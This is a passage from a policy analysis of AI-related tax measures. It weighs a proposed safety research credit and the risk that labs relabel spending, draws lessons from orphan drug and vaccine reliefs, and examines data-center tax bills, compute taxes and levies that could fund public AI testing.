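ARI's publication rule is a stronger safeguard. A lab that claims the credit for a discovery has to share it with its rivals, and a credit of 25% of the research cost is poor compensation for giving up a commercial secret. Labs would therefore have a reason to claim only work they don't mind giving away. The rule would also spread any capability gains that labs did claim, which might speed up the whole industry. However, in an idealized model by Gan in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, the race slows because no lab can get ahead. Allowing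 labs to redact findings for security weakens the safeguard, since they could use redactions to protect trade secrets.

Congress could also limit the credit to research with little commercial payoff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the economic case for this. Companies have already refined current alignment methods extensively, but many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for more powerful systems. Exploratory safety research probably gets too little money because its upfront costs are high and its benefits spill over to others.

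### Relabelling

Relabelling other spending as research costs a company less than doing more research, and it only requires changing the accounts. The best-known evidence comes from China, where the government cut the tax rate from 25% to 15% for companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on research (3% for large companies). A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million could save 10 million yuan a year by raising its research spending from just under 30 million yuan to just over it.

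Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded to these cuts. Many reported research spending just above the threshold for the tax cut. Their administrative costs were unusually low at that point, which suggests that they had relabelled some office expenses as research. The economists estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

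ARI's credit would have a similar threshold, and its eight areas would make it easy to cross. "AI security" includes protection against unauthorized access, which every large technology company already pays for. Research on how people work with AI can be ordinary product design. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on alignment and interpretability and $400 million on security, privacy and product research that fits the list. If it raises the total slightly, it gets a $125 million credit, four fifths of it for the security, privacy and product research. Judging by Meta's claim, described earlier, that its data centers are experiments, companies may stretch a loose definition a long way to get a research credit.

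The Chinese results also provide the best defense. Roughly three quarters of the reported research was real, and the economists judged the program worthwhile if research had even modest benefits for other companies. They found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common. But China's threshold was a fixed share of sales, so a company with little research could reach it only with a large change. Under ARI's plan, a company could beat the previous year's total by relabelling one more small project each year.

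The AI credit would be harder to police than the Chinese tax cut. An auditor can recognize office rent in a research budget, but may not be able to tell whether an experiment on a model's reasoning was meant to make the model more honest or better at mathematics. According to TaxProf Blog, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge that the IRS may lack the expertise. They propose starting with broad categories of spending that the IRS can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities. That would get a credit started sooner, but the broadest definitions would apply in the first years, when companies learn what they can claim.

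### What the lab does with the money it saves

Even if a lab claims only genuine safety work, it can spend the tax saving on anything. In the earlier example, half of the $20 million increase would have happened anyway:

| | Credit on all $120 million | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the lab receives | $30 million | $5 million |
| Extra safety work | $10 million | $10 million |
| Change in money for everything else | +$20 million | −$5 million |

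If the credit applies to the whole amount, the lab does $10 million more safety work and has $20 million more for chips, salaries or dividends. If it applies only to the increase, the lab has to put in $5 million of its own money. In general, a credit leaves a lab with less money for other things only if the credit costs the government less than a dollar per extra dollar of safety work.

In practice, $20 million would barely affect a frontier lab's capabilities. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure every five hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. For a lab that spent $1 billion a year on safety, the same proportions would leave about $170 million, which would cover a day and a half of spending at Anthropic's rate. Extra cash also changes these companies' plans less than it would change a small company's.

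Arbel argues that the problem was never a shortage of cash. Arbel says OpenAI's 20% pledge to its team for controlling superintelligent AI turned into 1% to 2%. A credit would change how a research director decides which project gets the next group of engineers or chips. The figures partly support this. After the ordinary deduction and the research credit, an extra dollar of qualifying research costs a profitable lab about 73 cents. If ARI's credit came on top and reduced deductions in the usual way, an extra dollar of safety research would cost about 53 cents. That would make safety work more than a quarter cheaper than capabilities work, a much bigger difference than any current tax rule makes.

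Scarce computing further weakens the objection. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and internal use, and Anthropic says demand has usually exceeded supply. More safety work may therefore leave less computing for capabilities research. But a shared pool also makes claims harder to check, because a lab may use the same chips to test a model for dangerous behavior and train its successor on the same day. The lab would need to record each job and its purpose.

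Cheaper safety can also encourage labs to race a little harder, as the previous section's model showed, and no accounting rule would prevent that.

### Labs without profits, and nonprofits

As with the research credit, a lab without profits would have to wait to use an ordinary safety credit. At an 8% discount rate, a five-year wait would cut the value of a $30 million credit to about $20 million, or from 25 cents per dollar of safety work to 17 cents.

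In a footnote, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers with losses. All of these have precedents. Since 2023, clean-energy companies have been able to sell many of their federal tax credits to profitable companies, usually for several percent less than face value. Congress also let nonprofits and local governments receive many of those credits as cash. It could do the same for a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it would have to drop the exclusion for grant-funded research.

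Cash payments attract more dubious claims. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for more than a sixth of the country's research tax relief in 2021–22. The rate was much higher in the program for smaller companies, which could receive cash for losses. A safety credit would have far fewer claimants, perhaps a few dozen, so the government could audit every one. For a frontier lab, a refundable credit with a full audit seems better than one the lab can't use for years.

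### Orphan drugs and vaccines

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a credit for half the cost of human trials of drugs for rare diseases. Congress cut the credit to a quarter of that cost in 2017. About ten such drugs had reached the market in the decade before the law, and regulators have approved hundreds since. Arbel presents this as proof that a credit can redirect wealthy companies toward work they had neglected.

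The credit can't account for all of the law's success, because the law also protected each approved drug for seven years from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. For a successful drug, that protection can be worth far more than the credit.

Wesley Yin (2008), in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that the law led to a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases. The effect was much more limited for the rarest diseases, where a company could expect few sales even with cheaper trials. Yin later found that companies also responded by developing drugs for small groups of patients within common diseases. Some of those drugs were valuable, but they didn't treat the neglected diseases that Congress had in mind.

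Britain tried a more narrowly targeted tax relief. From 2002, companies could deduct an extra 50% of the cost of research on vaccines and treatments for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV. At the 30% tax rate of the time, this saved them 15 pence per pound spent. Large companies eventually had to declare that the relief had led them to do more research. Few companies claimed it, and the government let it end in 2017. The relief lowered research costs, but most people with these diseases still lived in countries that couldn't pay much for a vaccine.

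These cases suggest that a credit works best on research that is already close to being profitable. In AI safety, that means work that makes a product more reliable or easier to sell, which is also the work most likely to improve capabilities. Research on how to control systems that don't exist yet is more like research on a malaria vaccine. A 25% credit still leaves the lab paying most of the cost of work that brings in no revenue.

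The orphan drug credit also relies on facts that outsiders can check. A disease generally counts as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug qualifies before the company can claim any costs. AI safety has no number comparable to a patient count for deciding which work qualifies.

### Who should decide, and who should get the money?

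Congress could write a short list of eligible work, such as interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and research on controlling AI agents. The IRS could apply it quickly, but the list would go out of date, and companies would word their project descriptions to match it. Alternatively, a certifier could approve projects in advance, as the FDA does for orphan drugs. It could ask what a project would teach the lab about safety and whether the lab would do it for commercial reasons alone. Hashim and colleagues describe three frontier AI bills, two of which rely on independent verification organizations and one of which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If any of these bills passed, the organizations or evaluators it relies on could also review claims for the credit.

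A certifier should not rely on one test score. Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 out of 1 on the usual scoring of R-Judge. That is higher than five of the 21 real models they compared, even though those five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree. The same models also ranked very differently on different benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best of 18 scores for not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst for recognizing harmless records. A company that could choose its own test could probably find one it passes.

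Another option is to limit the credit to what labs pay outside evaluators. An invoice from an unrelated organization is harder to relabel than a salary, and an evaluator that builds no models has no capabilities work of its own to subsidize. Nonprofits couldn't claim the credit but would benefit from higher demand. However, labs would choose and pay their own evaluators, and most alignment research, which labs do themselves, would get nothing. The credit might also pay for what labs already have to do. In December 2026, a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A credit for those audits would add nothing unless it paid for tests beyond the required ones.

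Grants avoid several of these problems. The government chooses the project, a nonprofit or university can receive the money, and the budget limits the cost. In the example where half of the increase would have happened anyway, a credit on the whole amount costs $30 million and produces $10 million of extra safety work. Grants of $30 million would do better if more than a third of the money paid for work that would not otherwise happen. That seems likely for exploratory research with no commercial sponsor, as long as there are enough qualified people to hire. But grant programs depend on yearly budgets and on officials who can judge the proposals. Outside researchers also may not get access to the most advanced models, whereas a credit reaches people who already have it.

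*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests letting labs choose projects and having the government add money according to how many labs contribute. Under the formula it recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one lab gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four labs give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This favors research that is useful to several competitors and gives no public money to one lab's private product work. Labs could exploit the formula by trading contributions or posing as several donors, so it needs rules against both.

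The government could also reward companies for safety results rather than for safety spending. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that a company pay a deposit when it develops a model and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. No one would have to decide which research counts as safety, because a lab could use any method that worked to get its deposit back. But the refund would depend only on harms that appear within the period, and a lab that took a serious risk and got lucky would receive the same refund as a careful one.

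## What would ending data-center tax breaks or taxing compute do?

Ending expensing for data centers and adding a 4% tax on their sales would cut investment in servers by about 6%, based on the Congressional Budget Office's usual estimate of how companies respond to tax changes. At the 2026 pace, server investment grows by that much in about six weeks. The sponsors of these proposals mostly want money for workers and communities harmed by AI. None of the bills described here would pay for testing AI models, though Congress could write a tax that did.

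### Wyden's plan for new data centers

In August 2026, the staff of Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to raise taxes on data centers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would take three tax breaks away from new ones:

- bonus depreciation
- investment from opportunity-zone funds
- the favorable treatment of rent paid to real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own property and generally pay no corporate income tax on profit they pass to shareholders.

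The staff argue that companies will build data centers without these incentives because demand is so strong. This fits the evidence that most current spending would have happened anyway.

The plan also includes a new tax on the gross receipts (total sales) of data center operators in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate." It would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers. All but the largest operators would get relief for equipment they put into service before 2024. For example, an eligible data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax.

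A company that uses its own data centers to run its own AI products has no sales of computing to tax. For the largest companies, the staff would therefore tax either actual receipts or the data center's costs plus a profit markup, whichever is higher. If a data center costs $3 billion a year, including a share of the servers' price, and the markup is 20%, the company would owe tax on at least $3.6 billion. At a 3% rate, the tax would be at least $108 million a year.

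The staff suggest applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also cover any data center that sells more than half of its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on computing. Anthropic would easily count as such a customer. The operator would owe the tax but could try to recover it by raising rents.

Draft legislation that Wyden released on October 23 would also end research credits for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If the IRS accepts Meta's claim for AI chips, losing the credit would cost Meta more than twice as much per dollar of chips as losing expensing.

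Democrats won 54 Senate seats in November, and Wyden will chair the committee from January 2027, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). The president could still veto a tax bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Wyden told Oregon reporters that health care would come first.

### Other bills in Congress

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, S. 5054. It would deny bonus depreciation to data centers that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI, unless they are certified Gold or Platinum under LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The bill would also make large data centers report their use of energy, water and backup power, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026).

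Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed a federal tax equal to 100% of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data center (Bramwell 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). If a state waived $600 million of sales tax on $10 billion of servers, the company would owe the federal government $600 million. No state would then have a reason to offer the exemption, so all states would stop competing on it at once. The tax could also reduce investment more than the loss of federal expensing would, since a sales tax exemption is worth more.

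Three other bills would tax electricity, the use of AI or AI companies (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*; Faivre and Cen).

| Sponsor and bill | What Congress would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Electricity in data centers above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Greg Casar, H.R. 10044 | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | A trust fund for job programs |
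| Bernie Sanders, S. 4825 | Large AI companies, through a one-time tax based on their stock | A public wealth fund |

Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to the Finance Committee on June 18, and it had gone no further, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists other options, from water fees to a tax on robotaxis. He wants taxes to make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centers impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. Safety testing isn't among the aims in his summary.

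### Losing a postponement, or paying on every sale

Ending expensing for data centers would only bring tax payments forward, so the government would collect more at first and less afterward. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that Warner's bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, when companies would be taking the deductions they had to postpone. They estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after accounting for a slightly smaller economy.

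These Tax Foundation economists assume the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027. That could be much too low, since four hyperscalers alone planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. But they also assume only 10% of the data centers would get a green certificate. Expensing is worth about $260 million on $10 billion of servers, so many owners would probably pay for a greener building to keep it.

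A receipts tax is a permanent cost that a company owes whether or not it makes a profit. Lautz and his coauthors warn that a 4% rate can equal 40% or even 200% of a company's net income. An operator with $100 of sales and $90 of costs makes $10 and owes $4 of it in tax. With $98 of costs, it makes $2 and still owes $4. With $65 of costs, it makes $35 and owes only 11% of its profit.

The two changes would therefore hurt different companies. Ending expensing would mainly affect profitable owners. A receipts tax would be hardest on operators with thin margins or losses, such as a young company that borrows heavily to buy chips and rent them out. It would also apply to unprofitable AI labs that run their own data centers.

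To compare the effects on investment, suppose a data center's servers cost $10 billion, and its power, staff and space cost another $5 billion in present value. With expensing, its owner breaks even if the present value of its receipts is $15 billion. At an 8% discount rate, the proposals would raise that amount as follows:

| Tax rules | Receipts needed | Increase | Fall in server investment |
|---|---|---|---|
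| Current law | $15.00 billion | | |
| No bonus depreciation | $15.33 billion | 2.2% | 2% |
| 2% receipts tax | $15.31 billion | 2.0% | 2% |
| 4% receipts tax | $15.63 billion | 4.2% | 4% |
| No bonus depreciation and a 4% receipts tax | $15.97 billion | 6.5% | 6% |

The last column applies the Congressional Budget Office's estimate to the income the servers must bring in. With the stronger response that House and colleagues found for equipment, the combined fall would be about 13%.

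Critics of Wyden's plan call it a national internet tax that nearly every American would pay (Schmad 2026, *Top Senate Dem's new tax idea gets torched*). Operators would probably pass some of the tax on to customers. Even if they passed on all of a 4% tax, a product for which computing makes up a tenth of the cost would become only about 0.4% more expensive. When computing is scarce, operators may already be charging as much as customers will pay, in which case they would have to bear more of the tax themselves.

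The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, makes a better objection in *Roundtable Weekly*. It says Wyden would not be removing special incentives, because bonus depreciation and the REIT rules apply broadly to other kinds of investment. Under his plan, a trucking company could still expense its trucks, but a data center owner couldn't expense its servers. Someone who supports neutral taxation needs a separate reason to treat data centers worse, such as the harm they do to others.

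Views on this don't follow party lines neatly. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute said companies will build data centers without subsidies, and that the obvious first step is "nixing all the subsidies."

### Would the data centers move abroad?

Lautz and colleagues warn that taxing only American data centers could drive them overseas, and that other AI investment might follow. Lincicome similarly argues that blocking data centers would send jobs, tax revenue and influence abroad.

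The argument is weaker for expensing than for a receipts tax. Equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify for US bonus depreciation, so if Congress ended the break, a hyperscaler couldn't get it back by moving its servers abroad. But ending it would remove an advantage American sites have now, making some foreign sites relatively more attractive, especially in countries with generous rules of their own, such as Britain.

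The loss is also modest compared with the other costs of running a data center. For $10 billion of servers that draw 250 megawatts, losing expensing would cost about as much as paying an extra 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years. Power prices differ by more than that between many countries, and companies haven't moved all of their data centers to the countries with the cheapest power.

Wyden's staff reply that the United States leads in advanced data center infrastructure and that "non-tax barriers" may keep companies from leaving. US export controls on the most advanced chips are probably one such barrier. Power is a less reliable one. Few countries can quickly supply a gigawatt data center, but long waits for a grid connection in the United States give companies a reason to look abroad regardless of taxes.

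A receipts tax gives companies a stronger reason to leave, since a data center in Canada could serve American customers without paying it. The staff paper leaves this problem for later, but it does cover data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to US customers. If the owner of one claimed that it was a foreign asset, American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments. Congress could require the same withholding for data centers in Canada, although customers often don't know which data center does their computing.

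### When does a compute tax make sense?

A tax on compute, meaning computing power, can apply to capital, such as chips and data centers, or to output, such as tokens, images and AI services. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood draw this distinction in a Brookings working paper, according to *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026). They prefer the tax on output, provided that businesses don't pay it on what they buy for production. It would then work like an ordinary sales tax on people who use AI at home.

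The reason for exempting businesses is that computing is an ingredient in other products. Taxing it raises the cost of designing a drug, forecasting the weather or detecting fraud, so companies produce less. Economists generally prefer to tax final consumption rather than production. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Casar's bill seems to do nearly the opposite of what they recommend. One of its sponsors says it will tax uses of AI especially when they lead to job cuts, and those are mostly business uses.

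Korinek and Lockwood see a compute tax as a possible response to a future in which machines do most of their work without people, according to the Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. About three quarters of federal revenue now comes from taxes on labor, and that source would shrink if wages fell. As long as people mainly use AI to get more done themselves, though, a compute tax would slow the growth that pays for public services.

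The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, is less willing to wait. He has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Albrecht replies that Congress couldn't define taxable compute well. A narrow definition would lead companies to relabel their computing, and a broad one would cover laptops and video games. He also argues that one company's computing may benefit others, for instance when its experience makes chips cheaper for everyone, which would be a reason to subsidize computing. But he says he is skeptical of such arguments, whether for a tax or a subsidy.

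Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the two main goals of an AI tax, slowing AI down and raising money, conflict because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to collect. A compute tax on training also brings in less as training becomes more efficient. A tax on windfall profits would avoid the conflict because it wouldn't discourage investment, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

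In a Tax Policy Center article, Gordon and Patel instead favor taxing capital income in general more effectively. They cite a study of how AI might affect the federal debt, which is on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Even in the most optimistic scenario, AI growth only lowers the 2056 figure to about 126%. AI reduces the projected debt most when it destroys jobs and the gains go to owners of capital, even though the government taxes those gains lightly. If the government taxed them at ordinary rates, the debt would end up below today's 101% of GDP.

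Congress could do this without deciding what counts as AI, by raising the corporate and capital gains rates or by ending the rule that wipes out the tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. These taxes would reach the profits from AI wherever they appeared, but they wouldn't make labs more careful.

### Could these taxes make AI safer?

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by making it more expensive, to redistribute the costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. They list catastrophic risk among the harms AI could cause to third parties. A tax's effect on safety depends on whether it could slow the build-out, fund public testing or pressure labs to accept outside tests.

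The taxes now proposed are too small to slow AI much. Hyperscalers planned to increase investment by 80% in 2026. At that growth rate, delaying the build-out by a full year instead of six weeks would require investment to fall by 44%. Based on the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, that would take a receipts tax of about 47%, far outside the range in which anyone has measured how companies respond.

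Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a more direct way to slow down. Their draft bill would pause the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws to regulate AI and its effects on energy costs and the environment, according to Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*.

Even a large tax would be a poorly targeted way to address a danger, because a lab pays the same for a chip, a kilowatt-hour or a token whether it is building a more dangerous model or testing one. If a lab had a second model check every answer for signs of misuse, it would also pay a token tax on the checking unless the law exempted it. If Wyden's draft ended the research credit for rented computing as well as for owned chips, safety experiments on rented servers would lose a credit worth about 6 cents per dollar. In the race model described earlier,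 more expensive computing can make labs either more or less careful.

#### Paying for public tests

A small tax can pay for a lot of testing without slowing data-center construction. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data center with $10 billion of servers drawing 250 megawatts would pay about $22 million a year, which is unlikely to stop anyone from building it.

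Her bill also shows how an earmarked levy, a tax whose revenue the law reserves for a named purpose, would work. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, 2026) would send a fifth of the money to an existing federal trust fund for cleaning up hazardous waste. If Congress reserved that fifth for a public AI evaluator instead, the evaluator would get about $350 million a year, roughly a third of the earlier estimate for Anthropic's safety computing.

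Faivre and Cen argue in general terms for using an AI tax to fund oversight, but the bills by Salinas and Casar reserve their revenue for other purposes, and Wyden wants to help displaced workers. A levy to fund public evaluation is therefore so far only a possible design.

Unlike outside evaluators now, an evaluator funded by the tax wouldn't need fees or gifts from the labs it tests. But the tax might not increase the evaluator's total budget, because Congress could cut its ordinary funding by as much as the tax brought in. Faivre and Cen also note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts. Even a well-funded evaluator would need a legal right to examine models before their release, which a tax bill might not provide.

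#### A write-off with conditions

Warner's bill already makes expensing depend on an outside certificate, but the certificate covers the building. Similarly, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has proposed to Wyden's committee a tax on data centers' energy use that could change from year to year if the owner cuts household electricity rates by at least 1%. In AI safety, the closest proposal is Arbel's tax credit for businesses that buy from a certified AI provider. No one appears to have proposed making the hardware write-off depend on outside tests of AI models.

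Such a rule would have to link the owner of the servers, which takes the deduction, to the lab that builds the model. Congress could let the owner of an AI data center deduct the full cost of its servers in the first year only if every large AI developer using them had its models tested by an approved evaluator. The owner would then have a reason to require testing in its rental contracts. Because labs train new models on the servers for years afterward, the law would also need to take back the tax saving if a later model went untested.

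The $260 million at stake on $10 billion of servers would probably be more than enough to get the tests done, but it is much less likely to make a lab hold back a model that does badly on them. Over a five-year life, $10 billion of servers cost about $167 million a month, so leaving them idle for two months would cost more than the write-off is worth. Losing the write-off would also matter little to an owner without taxable profit. The White House has already told frontier developers to hire outside auditors, so the condition would mainly add a penalty for those that didn't.

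Wyden's plan would make this design harder because it would abolish the write-off to which Congress would attach the conditions. Congress could still charge a lower receipts tax to data centers whose AI customers had passed outside tests. For the $10 billion of servers in the earlier example, cutting the rate from 4% to 2% would save the owner about $300 million before income tax, so the incentive would be about as strong as one tied to the write-off.
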